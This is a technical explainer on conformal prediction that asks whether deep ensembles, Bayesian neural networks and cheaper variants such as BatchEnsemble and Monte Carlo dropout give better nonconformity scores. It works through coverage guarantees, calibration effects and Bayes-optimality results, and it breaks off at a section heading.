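# Do deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks give confidence scores good enough for conformal prediction?

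## What conformal prediction needs from a confidence score

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that expresses a predictive model's uncertainty by returning a set of answers instead of a single one. Under one mild assumption about the data, the set contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. For an image classifier, the set is a list of labels. For a model that predicts a number, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure, it is an interval. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the earliest form of the method in 1998. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, now the most widely used variant, in 2002.

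Conformal prediction works with any model that provides a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input, with higher values for a worse fit. A neural network classifier already outputs a probability for every label, from which a score can be computed. Those probabilities are often unreliable, and deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks are meant to improve them. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained separately from a different random start. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one setting of them, and averages its predictions over that distribution. Both usually need much more computation than a single network. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how the conformal procedure uses the score.

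### The procedure

Let α be the error rate the user will tolerate. Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true answer, so α = 0.1 corresponds to 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction has four steps.

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data.
2. Take n further labelled examples that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute the score of the true answer for each.
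3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean "round up".)
4. For a new input, score every candidate answer and keep each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose the score is one minus the model's probability for the label, and the 90th smallest score is 0.8. The procedure then keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives an image 0.55 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.15 in total for all other labels, the set is {cat, dog}. If it gives an image 0.97 for "cat", the set is {cat}.

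If the calibration set is very small, the prediction sets are useless. With eight calibration examples, the formula sets the threshold to the ninth smallest of eight scores. That score does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every label.

The calibration examples have to be new to the model, so no member of an ensemble may train on them. A network usually fits its training examples more closely than fresh ones, which would make the scores on training data, and the threshold computed from them, too low. The guarantee also fails if someone compares two models on the calibration set, picks the more accurate one and then calibrates it on the same points, a case that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets as an exercise. Anyone choosing between an ensemble and a single network therefore needs separate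 data for the choice.

### The guarantee and the ranking argument

For any model and any score, the procedure satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The upper bound requires scores without ties, and adding a tiny amount of random noise to each score ensures this. With 99 calibration points, the bounds are 90% and 91%, and without ties the probability is exactly 90%.

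Conformal prediction assumes only that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This holds for independent draws from one distribution and for draws without replacement from a fixed pool. It fails under distribution shift, when the test data come from a different distribution than the calibration data.

The proof relies on ranking the 99 calibration scores together with the score of the new input's true answer, which is not yet known. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank among the 100 scores is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90%.

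This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, and it uses only the order of the scores. Any increasing transformation of the scores therefore leaves every prediction set unchanged, so a surprising amount of miscalibration is harmless. Temperature scaling, the standard repair for a network whose probabilities are too extreme, divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number. With two classes and one minus the probability as the score, it changes no prediction set, because it never changes which of any two probabilities is larger. With more classes, it can reorder labels belonging to different inputs and so change the sets.

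The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as test inputs. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, if the draws are independent, the long-run coverage from one set of 99 calibration points follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) report in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that with a thousand points, coverage is usually between 88% and 92%. A coverage gap of a point or two between two models, measured with one modest calibration set, is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

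### A score made of noise

The guarantee holds even for a useless score, such as random noise, which Angelopoulos and Bates use as their limiting case. Suppose there are ten classes and each label's score is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, whatever the input. The ranking argument still applies, so the true label falls under the threshold 90% of the time. Each of the nine wrong labels also falls under it 90% of the time, because their scores come from the same random source, so the average set holds nine of the ten labels.

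A classifier whose top label is right 90% of the time could reach the same 90% coverage with one label per input. Both methods are valid, but only the one with smaller prediction sets is useful.

### Four meanings of "good enough"

Coverage at the target rate therefore does not show that a score is good. Whether the scores from ensembles and Bayesian neural networks are "good enough" depends on several properties, four of which recur in the literature: validity, efficiency, even coverage, and coverage under shift.

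Validity means that marginal coverage, the coverage averaged over all inputs, reaches the target. If the data are exchangeable, the conformal step achieves this with any score, even random noise, so a model that takes more compute does not improve validity.

Efficiency means small prediction sets at a given coverage. It depends heavily on the score, which can make the difference between a set of nine labels and a set of one. Set sizes are only comparable at equal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the procedure with the smallest average set is not necessarily the best, because sets should also be larger for hard inputs and smaller for easy ones.

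Marginal coverage does not guarantee even coverage across a population. If group A makes up 90% of a population and group B 10%, a method that always covers A and never covers B has 90% marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients what range of improvement to expect from a drug. The doctor's statements can be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Each patient would like conditional coverage, meaning coverage at the target rate for their own value of the input.

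Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee conditional coverage in a finite sample and still give informative sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues present a short proof. Suppose a method has 90% conditional coverage for every possible distribution, and suppose the inputs are continuous, so that no exact value ever repeats. Pick any input x and any answer y. Alter the distribution so that a draw is exactly the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε, and otherwise comes from the original distribution. Under the altered distribution the answer at x is always y, so the method must include y in its set at x at least 90% of the time. As ε shrinks to zero, samples of size n from the two distributions become practically identical, and so do the method's sets. So under the original distribution too, the set at x includes y at least 90% of the time. Since x and y were arbitrary, this holds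 for every input and every answer. For a numerical answer, the expected length of the interval is therefore infinite. With ten labels, the set contains at least nine on average, which is no better than a score of pure noise.

Weaker forms of conditional coverage are also impractical to guarantee. Barber and colleagues consider 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Running the ordinary procedure at 99.5% achieves this, since an overall error rate of 0.5% cannot amount to more than 5% inside any such group. They prove that no method does essentially better in expected interval length. It does work to fix a limited number of groups in advance and compute a separate threshold for each, provided every group has at least about 1/α calibration examples. Beyond those groups, how even the coverage is depends on how well the score separates hard inputs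 from easy ones, and it has to be measured. A common check sorts test cases by the size of their prediction set and reports the lowest coverage in any size band.

Conditional coverage is a little awkward for images, because an image with exactly one correct label has coverage of either 0% or 100% once the threshold is fixed. Even coverage across classes, groups or levels of difficulty makes more sense for images than even coverage across single inputs.

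Under distribution shift, exchangeability fails and conformal prediction no longer guarantees coverage. Coverage is then the share of new cases whose true answer scores below the threshold set before the shift, and whether it stays near 90% depends on the model and the score. A model that takes more compute has more room to improve coverage under shift than to improve validity, and much of the argument for ensembles and Bayesian neural networks rests on this.

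### The basic scores, and the network to beat

For classification, the simplest score is one minus the model's probability for the candidate label, as in the worked example. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists it as both LAC and THR; this report uses THR. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that if the probabilities are the true ones, keeping every label whose probability is above a single cut-off gives the smallest expected set size of any method with the same marginal coverage. Each label kept adds one to the size of the set and its own probability to the coverage, so the way to reach 90% coverage with the fewest labels is to take the most probable labels first, across all inputs together.

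The THR score keeps sets small on average by undercovering hard inputs, as an invented example shows. Half the inputs are easy, with label probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, and half are hard, with 0.50, 0.34 and 0.16. A cut-off at 0.34 keeps one label on the easy inputs and two on the hard ones. Coverage is 98% on the easy inputs and 84% on the hard ones, which averages to 91%, with 1.5 labels per set. Covering the hard inputs at 90% as well would require keeping all three of their labels, which would raise the average set size to two. The APS score, which adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked at or above the candidate, is meant to make coverage more even across inputs.

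THR sets can also be empty. Under the same cut-off, an input with a probability of 0.25 on each of four labels would get no label. As a simple remedy, Sadinle and colleagues suggest giving such inputs the one label an ordinary classifier would predict.

For numerical predictions, the basic score is the absolute residual, |y − f(x)|, the distance between a candidate value y and the model's prediction f(x). If the 90th smallest of 99 calibration residuals is 4 mmHg, every patient's interval is the prediction plus or minus 4 mmHg. These intervals are too wide where the outcome is predictable and too narrow where it is noisy. Because the score uses only the model's point prediction and not its uncertainty, an ensemble can shorten the intervals by predicting more accurately, but it cannot adapt their width to each patient.

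THR is optimal only to the extent that the model's probabilities are correct. The usual point of comparison is a single network, which is the default in practice because ordinary training already produces its probabilities. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes conventional networks as lacking reliable uncertainty estimates and rates deep ensembles the gold standard. The specific complaint about single networks is overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that networks such as ResNet were more confident in their predictions than their accuracy justified, and many later studies agreed.

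The conformal threshold corrects overconfidence only on average. Suppose a network gives 0.995 to a wrong label and 0.001 to the true one. The true label then scores 0.999, and a threshold of 0.8 excludes it. Raising the threshold enough to include it would put nearly every label in the prediction sets of hard images. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, found this pattern on several image datasets, using the cumulative APS score. Among misclassified images, coverage fell as the classifier's confidence rose, even after temperature scaling. An ensemble or a Bayesian neural network can do better only if its averaged prediction gives the true label more probability on these confidently misclassified images.

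The single networks used as baselines have changed since 2017. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image models on ImageNet and found that the newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on ordinary test data. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 0.094 between stated confidence and accuracy. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its gap was only 0.038. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with one parameter, cut the gaps to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. An ensemble may therefore beat an untuned single network only because the network lacked that parameter, so a temperature-scaled network is a fairer baseline.

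## How ensembles and Bayesian neural networks produce uncertainty estimates

Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks average the predictions of many networks. This average differs most from a single network's output where the networks disagree, so the size of the correction varies between predictions and can change the order of the conformal scores. Temperature scaling corrects every prediction with the same number, so it often leaves that order almost unchanged.

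### Averaging over the posterior

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w before any data arrive. The training data D turn it into the posterior p(w | D), which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. The prediction for an input x is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here p(y | x, w) is the output of one network with weights w. The integral averages that output over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. If the prior and the model are correct, no other prediction does better on average.

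Ordinary training keeps a single setting of the weights w, found by minimising a loss L(w). This loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−L(w)), so minimising the loss finds the weights with the highest posterior density (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021, *Laplace Redux*).

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Most practical methods replace it with an average over a modest number S of weight settings:

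p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, wₛ)

The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the settings wₛ. A neural network's posterior has many separate peaks, or modes, because very different weights can fit the data equally well. Some modes are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Other modes correspond to networks that give different predictions on new inputs. A method that stays near one mode will miss much of that variation.

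### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) gave the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each of the M members trains on the whole training set in a different random order, and the ensemble averages their predictions with equal weight. The default is M = 5. They also tried bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, and performance got worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually benefit from more data. Random starting weights and shuffling made the members different enough without resampling.

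For numerical predictions, each member has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

The fraction in the loss penalizes a small variance when the mean is far from the true value, and the logarithm penalizes a large variance everywhere. A common shortcut is to train ordinary networks on squared error and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. On a toy problem with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this shortcut gave worse uncertainty estimates than an ensemble whose members learn a variance.

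An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation and storage of a single network, for both training and prediction. The members train independently, so they can train in parallel.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, treat them as a crude approximation of the posterior predictive that gives equal weight to a handful of modes. Because each member contributes only one point, an ensemble misses the uncertainty around each mode, as the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) notes.

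### Four Bayesian approximations

**Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step to reduce overfitting, and is normally turned off afterward. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep it on during prediction. Each pass then uses a different random subset of units, and the prediction is the average of T passes. Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so each pass uses weights drawn from a distribution. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training approximately fits this distribution to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions.

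Monte Carlo dropout leaves training unchanged, so it works on existing networks trained with dropout. Prediction takes T passes, which can run in parallel. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues question the Bayesian interpretation when the dropout rate isn't tuned on the data, because an approximate posterior should depend on the data. They find it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. Calibration also varies with the network. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) applied Monte Carlo dropout to two image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 clothing images. A hierarchical version of VGG16 was more accurate but remained markedly overconfident, while GoogLeNet gave better-calibrated estimates.

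**Mean-field variational inference** learns a distribution over the weights during training. In the version by Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, every weight has its own Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, independent of the other weights. Training chooses all the means and deviations to minimise

KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)].

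q is the learned distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. The expectation rewards weights that fit the data. At each training step the algorithm draws random noise ε, sets each weight to μ + σε, and updates μ and σ by ordinary backpropagation. To predict, it draws several sets of weights and averages the outputs.

Giving each weight its own Gaussian doubles the number of parameters. According to Daxberger and colleagues, the training procedure also has to change considerably, and optimisation is slower and usually less stable without careful tuning. Because the Gaussians are independent, the approximate posterior q cannot represent weights that vary together, and it covers only the region around one mode.

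**The Laplace approximation** is applied after ordinary training. It places a Gaussian at the trained weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Gaussian is narrow where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights closely, and wide where the loss is flat, because many weights fit about equally well. A network with 11 million weights has a Hessian with more than 10¹⁴ entries, so practical versions approximate it. Daxberger and colleagues recommend treating only the last layer as uncertain and using a Kronecker factorisation, which builds the large matrix out of two small ones.

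This last-layer version does not need sampling at prediction time. The raw output of the network, its logit, becomes a Gaussian with mean f(x) and variance v(x), and a standard formula approximates the averaged probability. With two classes it is

p ≈ sigmoid( f(x) / √(1 + πv(x)/8) ).

The Laplace approximation works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. Suppose one input has a logit of 3 and a variance of 10, and another has a logit of 2 and almost no variance. A single network gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88. The Laplace approximation gives 0.79 and 0.88, which reverses their order. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it can therefore change THR prediction sets even with two classes.

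**Stochastic-gradient Markov chain sampling** collects weights from a random walk that visits each region of weight space roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed the basic version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, in 2011. It takes ordinary training steps and adds Gaussian noise to each, with a variance matched to the step size ε:

w ← w − (ε/2) ∇L(w) + noise of variance ε

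The algorithm estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. After a warm-up period, it saves a copy of the weights at intervals and averages the copies' predictions. It has to space the copies out because weights from consecutive steps resemble each other. According to *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, the resulting chains of weights tend to stay near a single mode.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to test how closely methods that need far less computation approximate the true posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient over the full training set at every step, and the study ran it on hundreds of specialised processors. Deep ensembles and stochastic-gradient sampling predicted well on new data, but their predictive distributions differed from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo,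 so good predictions do not prove that a method has found the posterior.

Daxberger and colleagues timed these methods against a single network. Deep ensembles, variational inference and a stochastic-gradient sampler took between two and five times as long in training and prediction. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through, nearly doubled the training time, and its predictions took more than ten times as long with 30 samples. The last-layer Laplace approximation added almost no training or prediction time.

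Ensembles and Bayesian approximations can also be combined by fitting a local distribution around each ensemble member. However, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that large plain ensembles match or beat these ensembles of Bayesian networks on test data similar to the training data.

### Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

Averaged predictions can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned too little (epistemic uncertainty). With several networks, the usual approach measures aleatoric uncertainty by how uncertain each network's own prediction is and epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differ.

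For regression, let member m predict the mean μₘ and the variance σₘ², and let μ* be the average of the means. The variance of the combined prediction is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)².

The mean of the networks' predicted variances is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted means is the epistemic part. Suppose one network predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 mmHg with a variance of 9, and another predicts 14 mmHg with a variance of 16. The average prediction is 12 mmHg. The aleatoric part is 12.5 and the epistemic part is 4, so the total variance is 16.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.1 mmHg.

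The epistemic part is often very small on ordinary test data. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, measured both parts for ten-member ensembles predicting California house prices on a rescaled outcome. The aleatoric part was 0.010 and the epistemic part 0.001, for a total of 0.011. A single network with a variance output had the same total, so on that dataset nearly all of the ensemble's spread was aleatoric uncertainty that one network can also estimate. When the test set included inputs with extreme values that the training set lacked, the epistemic part rose to 0.386.

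For classification, the measure is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p. It is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. With p̄ as the average of the members' probabilities,

H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + mutual information.

The average entropy is the aleatoric part. The mutual information, which is zero only if all members give the same probabilities, is the epistemic part.

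For example, two networks might assign three labels the probabilities (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.05, 0.94, 0.01), which average to (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). With natural logarithms, the networks' entropies are 0.224 and 0.254, with a mean of 0.239, and the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.742. The mutual information is the difference between 0.742 and 0.239, or 0.503, so about two thirds of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks.

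Now suppose both networks output (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). The average and its entropy are the same as before, but the mutual information is zero. The THR and APS scores depend only on the averaged probabilities, so the scores and the prediction sets at a given threshold are identical in the two cases. A conformal procedure that uses only averaged probabilities therefore cannot distinguish an image on which every network is uncertain from one on which the networks confidently predict different classes.

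Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the input features.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

The two networks in the example have top probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94, but their average has a top probability of 0.50. The top probability of the average equals the mean of the members' top probabilities if the members share a top label, and is lower otherwise. Similarly, the entropy of the average is always at least the mean of the members' entropies.

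Averaging the members' probabilities improves calibration if the members are overconfident, but makes the ensemble underconfident if they are already calibrated. Suppose two labels are equally common and two networks rely on unrelated features of the input. Whenever either network gives a label 0.9, that label is correct 90% of the time. If both give 0.9 to the same label, the independent evidence combines to odds of 81 to 1, so the label is correct about 99% of the time. The average is still 0.9, which is too low. If they give 0.9 to opposite labels, the average is 0.5, which is correct.

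Rahaman and Thiery prove a general version for two classes. Let Y be 1 or 0, and let p(X) be the predicted probability that Y is 1. They define the deviation from calibration as

DC(p) = E[(Y − p(X))² − p(X)(1 − p(X))].

It is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average p̄ of K models,

DC(p̄) = average of DC(pᵢ) − (1/K²) Σᵢⱼ E[(pᵢ(X) − pⱼ(X))²].

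The subtracted sum measures how much the models disagree, and it cannot be negative. Averaging therefore always pushes an ensemble towards underconfidence. Diversity among the members makes an ensemble useful, but it also strengthens this effect.

Their experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, shows both directions. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label, and lower is better.

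| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, no scaling | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble with one temperature fitted after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.77 |

Averaging reduced the calibration error of the unscaled networks, which were overconfident, but made it six times larger for the temperature-scaled networks, which were nearly calibrated. Fitting one temperature to the averaged probabilities removed most of the miscalibration, so Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging before scaling. The temperature needs held-out data separate from the conformal calibration set, but not much. They fitted it on 50 images for networks trained on about 1,000.

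Larger ensembles can be worse calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks with mixup on a small sample of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, and it tends to produce underconfident networks. The calibration error was 0.073 for one network, 0.124 for an ensemble of four and 0.139 for an ensemble of fifteen. On the full CIFAR-100 data with mixup, averaging twenty Monte Carlo dropout models raised the error from 0.049 to about 0.09, and averaging twenty SWAG models raised it from 0.033 to 0.055.

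For conformal prediction, the table's accuracy and log loss columns matter more than calibration error, because the conformal threshold corrects overconfidence and underconfidence on average. Every ensemble, including the badly calibrated one, is about eight points more accurate than the single networks and has a lower log loss. This suggests that averaging puts more probability on the true labels, which temperature scaling a single network cannot fully reproduce.

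Later results support the idea that whether averaging helps calibration depends on how well calibrated the members are. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the advantage of ensembles narrows once their members are calibrated. In the tests on California house prices by Blørstad and colleagues, every model overestimated its uncertainty. The single network was the best calibrated, because the ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout added epistemic variance to intervals that were already too wide. The newer image networks that Hekler and colleagues tested were already underconfident, so an untuned average of them would probably be even more underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery mention CAMixup as a promising remedy. It changes the training by applying mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident.

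### BatchEnsemble, a cheaper substitute

Cost is the main objection to deep ensembles, and several methods try to get the same benefit from little more than one network. Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba introduced one of the best known, BatchEnsemble, in 2020. All members share one weight matrix W in each layer, and member i has two short vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ, that rescale its rows and columns:

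Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate matrices have 1,048,576 weights. A four-member BatchEnsemble has 266,240, which is 1.6% more than a single matrix. All members can run in one batched pass.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Each averaging method used four members or four dropout passes.

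| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mutual information | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | none | 11.17 million | 15 min |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.022 | 11.17 million | 18 min |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 | 44.71 million | 75 min |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.002 | 11.22 million | 61 min |

BatchEnsemble had about the same accuracy and calibration error as the single network, and its members' predictions hardly differed. It saved memory but little training time, because each member still had to train on every example. Monte Carlo dropout was slightly less accurate than the single network but better calibrated, and it took only three more minutes to train.

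Zamyatin and colleagues then compared the members of each ensemble, using small fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members almost never gave different predictions, and their weights were nearly identical, while the deep ensemble's members disagreed substantially. This is partly because dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a matrix of rank one, so the members can have only a tiny fraction of the weight combinations open to independent networks. That constraint doesn't prove that their predictions must be alike. The test was also limited by its small scale. Wen and colleagues had reported better results with wider and deeper networks, which they trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that gain came from network size.

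Blørstad and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble on five tabular datasets and two time series, with ten members and two hidden layers of 32 units. They concluded that it matches deep ensembles and clearly outperforms Monte Carlo dropout. On Adult, a set of about 49,000 census records, BatchEnsemble had the best accuracy and log loss. It also had the best log loss on both time series, where they built it into a recurrent network. But on the two smaller classification datasets, all four methods, including the single network, had similar calibration errors. That result is weak evidence that BatchEnsemble can replace a deep ensemble, because the deep ensemble was not clearly better calibrated than the single network.

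Blørstad and colleagues suggest that weight sharing inside convolutional networks, the usual type for images, makes it hard for BatchEnsemble members to differ. They acknowledge that this cannot explain the MNIST result, which came from networks without convolutions. Network size may be part of the reason. In the California housing model, the single network had 1,410 parameters and BatchEnsemble had 3,704, so about 60% of the parameters belonged to individual members. The share was below 1% in the ResNet-18 and around 7% in the MNIST network, estimated from its layer sizes. Members with so few parameters of their own have little room to differ. If this is the reason, BatchEnsemble will work best on small networks, for which a full deep ensemble already takes little compute.

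## Why a correct Bayesian model would give the best score

If the Bayesian model is correct, its posterior predictive gives the conformal score with the smallest prediction sets on average. Neural networks fall short of this ideal in several ways.

### Conformal Bayes, split and full

Conformal Bayes uses the negative posterior predictive density as the nonconformity score:

s(x, y) = −p(y | x, D)

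The prediction set contains every answer whose density is above a cut-off. Many papers use −log p(y | x, D) as the score, which gives the same sets because the logarithm preserves the order of the densities. For classification, the density is the label's probability averaged over the posterior, so conformal Bayes applies the THR score to these averaged probabilities.

In the split version, the posterior comes from the training data alone. The set for each input is a highest-density region, the smallest region that contains a given share of the model's probability. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) cautions that the region is smallest only under the fitted model, which may be wrong.

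Like THR, conformal Bayes gets the smallest average set size by undercovering the noisiest inputs. Suppose the model correctly predicts a normal distribution for each patient's fall in blood pressure, and the prediction set contains every value with a density of at least 0.05. A patient with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg gets an interval of plus or minus 3.3 mmHg, which covers 90% of outcomes. With a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, the interval is plus or minus 4.7 mmHg and covers only 76%. With 10 mmHg, the density never reaches 0.05, so the set is empty.

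The split version sets aside some training data for calibration. Full conformal prediction uses all n labelled examples for both training and calibration. For a new input x and each candidate answer y, it adds the pair (x, y) to the data, refits the model and scores all n + 1 examples. It keeps y if more than a fraction α of these examples fit at least as badly as (x, y). With 100 candidate answers, it has to refit the model 100 times for every new input.

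Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, replace the refits with reweighting. By Bayes' rule, adding one observation multiplies the posterior by the probability each weight setting gives that observation. So they draw T settings θₜ from the posterior once, and for each candidate they give setting t the weight

wₜ = p(y | x, θₜ) / Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ).

Suppose three networks drawn from the posterior give the candidate "cat" the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Normalising these probabilities gives the networks weights of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. If the networks give the true label of some training image 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the image's density falls from a plain average of 0.63 to a weighted average of 0.45, because the candidate shifts the posterior towards the network that gives it the highest probability.

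Fong and Holmes tested this with a linear regression on 442 diabetes patients and a coverage target of 80%. Drawing 8,000 posterior samples took about 22 seconds, and computing the conformal intervals for the test patients took another 0.7 seconds. The intervals had an average width of 1.87, compared with 1.95 for split conformal prediction with a non-Bayesian regression (the lasso). Full conformal prediction with the lasso reached 1.86, so the improvement over split conformal prediction probably came from using all the data rather than from the Bayesian score.

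### Hoff's optimality result

Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, judges a method by its Bayes risk, which is the expected size of its prediction sets, averaged over the possible data-generating distributions and weighted by the prior. Hoff proved that full conformal prediction with the posterior predictive density as the score minimises this risk among methods with the same coverage.

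The reasoning builds on the ranking argument behind the coverage guarantee. Suppose we have ten measurements, nine near 10 and one at 30, and don't know which came last. Each is equally likely to be the last, so a method with exactly 90% coverage has to reject one of the ten if it came last. Rejecting the 30 keeps the prediction sets smallest on average. Under a sensible prior, samples of nine similar values are common, so a method that accepts 30 after such samples would often return large sets. Samples that already contain an outlier are rare, so accepting a value near 10 after one of them adds little to the average size. By Bayes' rule, the values that add least to the average size are those with the highest posterior predictive density given the other nine.

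The theorem rests on these conditions:

- The data are independent draws from one distribution, which could be any distribution with a density, or any distribution over a list of labels. This breadth forces every method with the same coverage to reject the same share of values within each unordered sample, so methods differ only in which values they reject.
- The prior does not rule out any range of outcomes. A prior that contains only normal distributions passes, because a normal density is positive everywhere. The truth therefore need not be normal for the theorem to hold.
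- The score of each value is its exact posterior predictive density given all the other values. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, point out that the usual shortcut, which leaves each example in the data used to score it, is equivalent for a normal model but not for a binomial one. The method of Fong and Holmes uses the shortcut.
- The competing methods have the same coverage as the conformal one under every distribution.

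Hoff claims optimality only among conformal procedures whose coverage is constant across distributions, but *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) describes the result as optimality among conformal procedures with equal or greater coverage. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that the proof does not establish optimality among all valid methods, conformal or not. It also reports that several large-sample analyses agree that the best score is the inverse of the true density p(y | x), which ranks answers exactly as the negative density does.

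In this theory, "correct" refers to the prior. Prediction sets are small on average over the distributions the prior makes likely, but may be large for others. The gains are modest in ordinary problems. Hoff applied the same theory to a linear regression with 100 observations and 75 coefficients, using exact normal intervals instead of conformal ones. When the true coefficients were as small as expected under the prior, the 90% intervals were about 10% narrower than the standard ones. The advantage shrank as the coefficients grew. A good prior helps most when there are few observations per parameter.

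### Do Bayesian neural networks meet the conditions?

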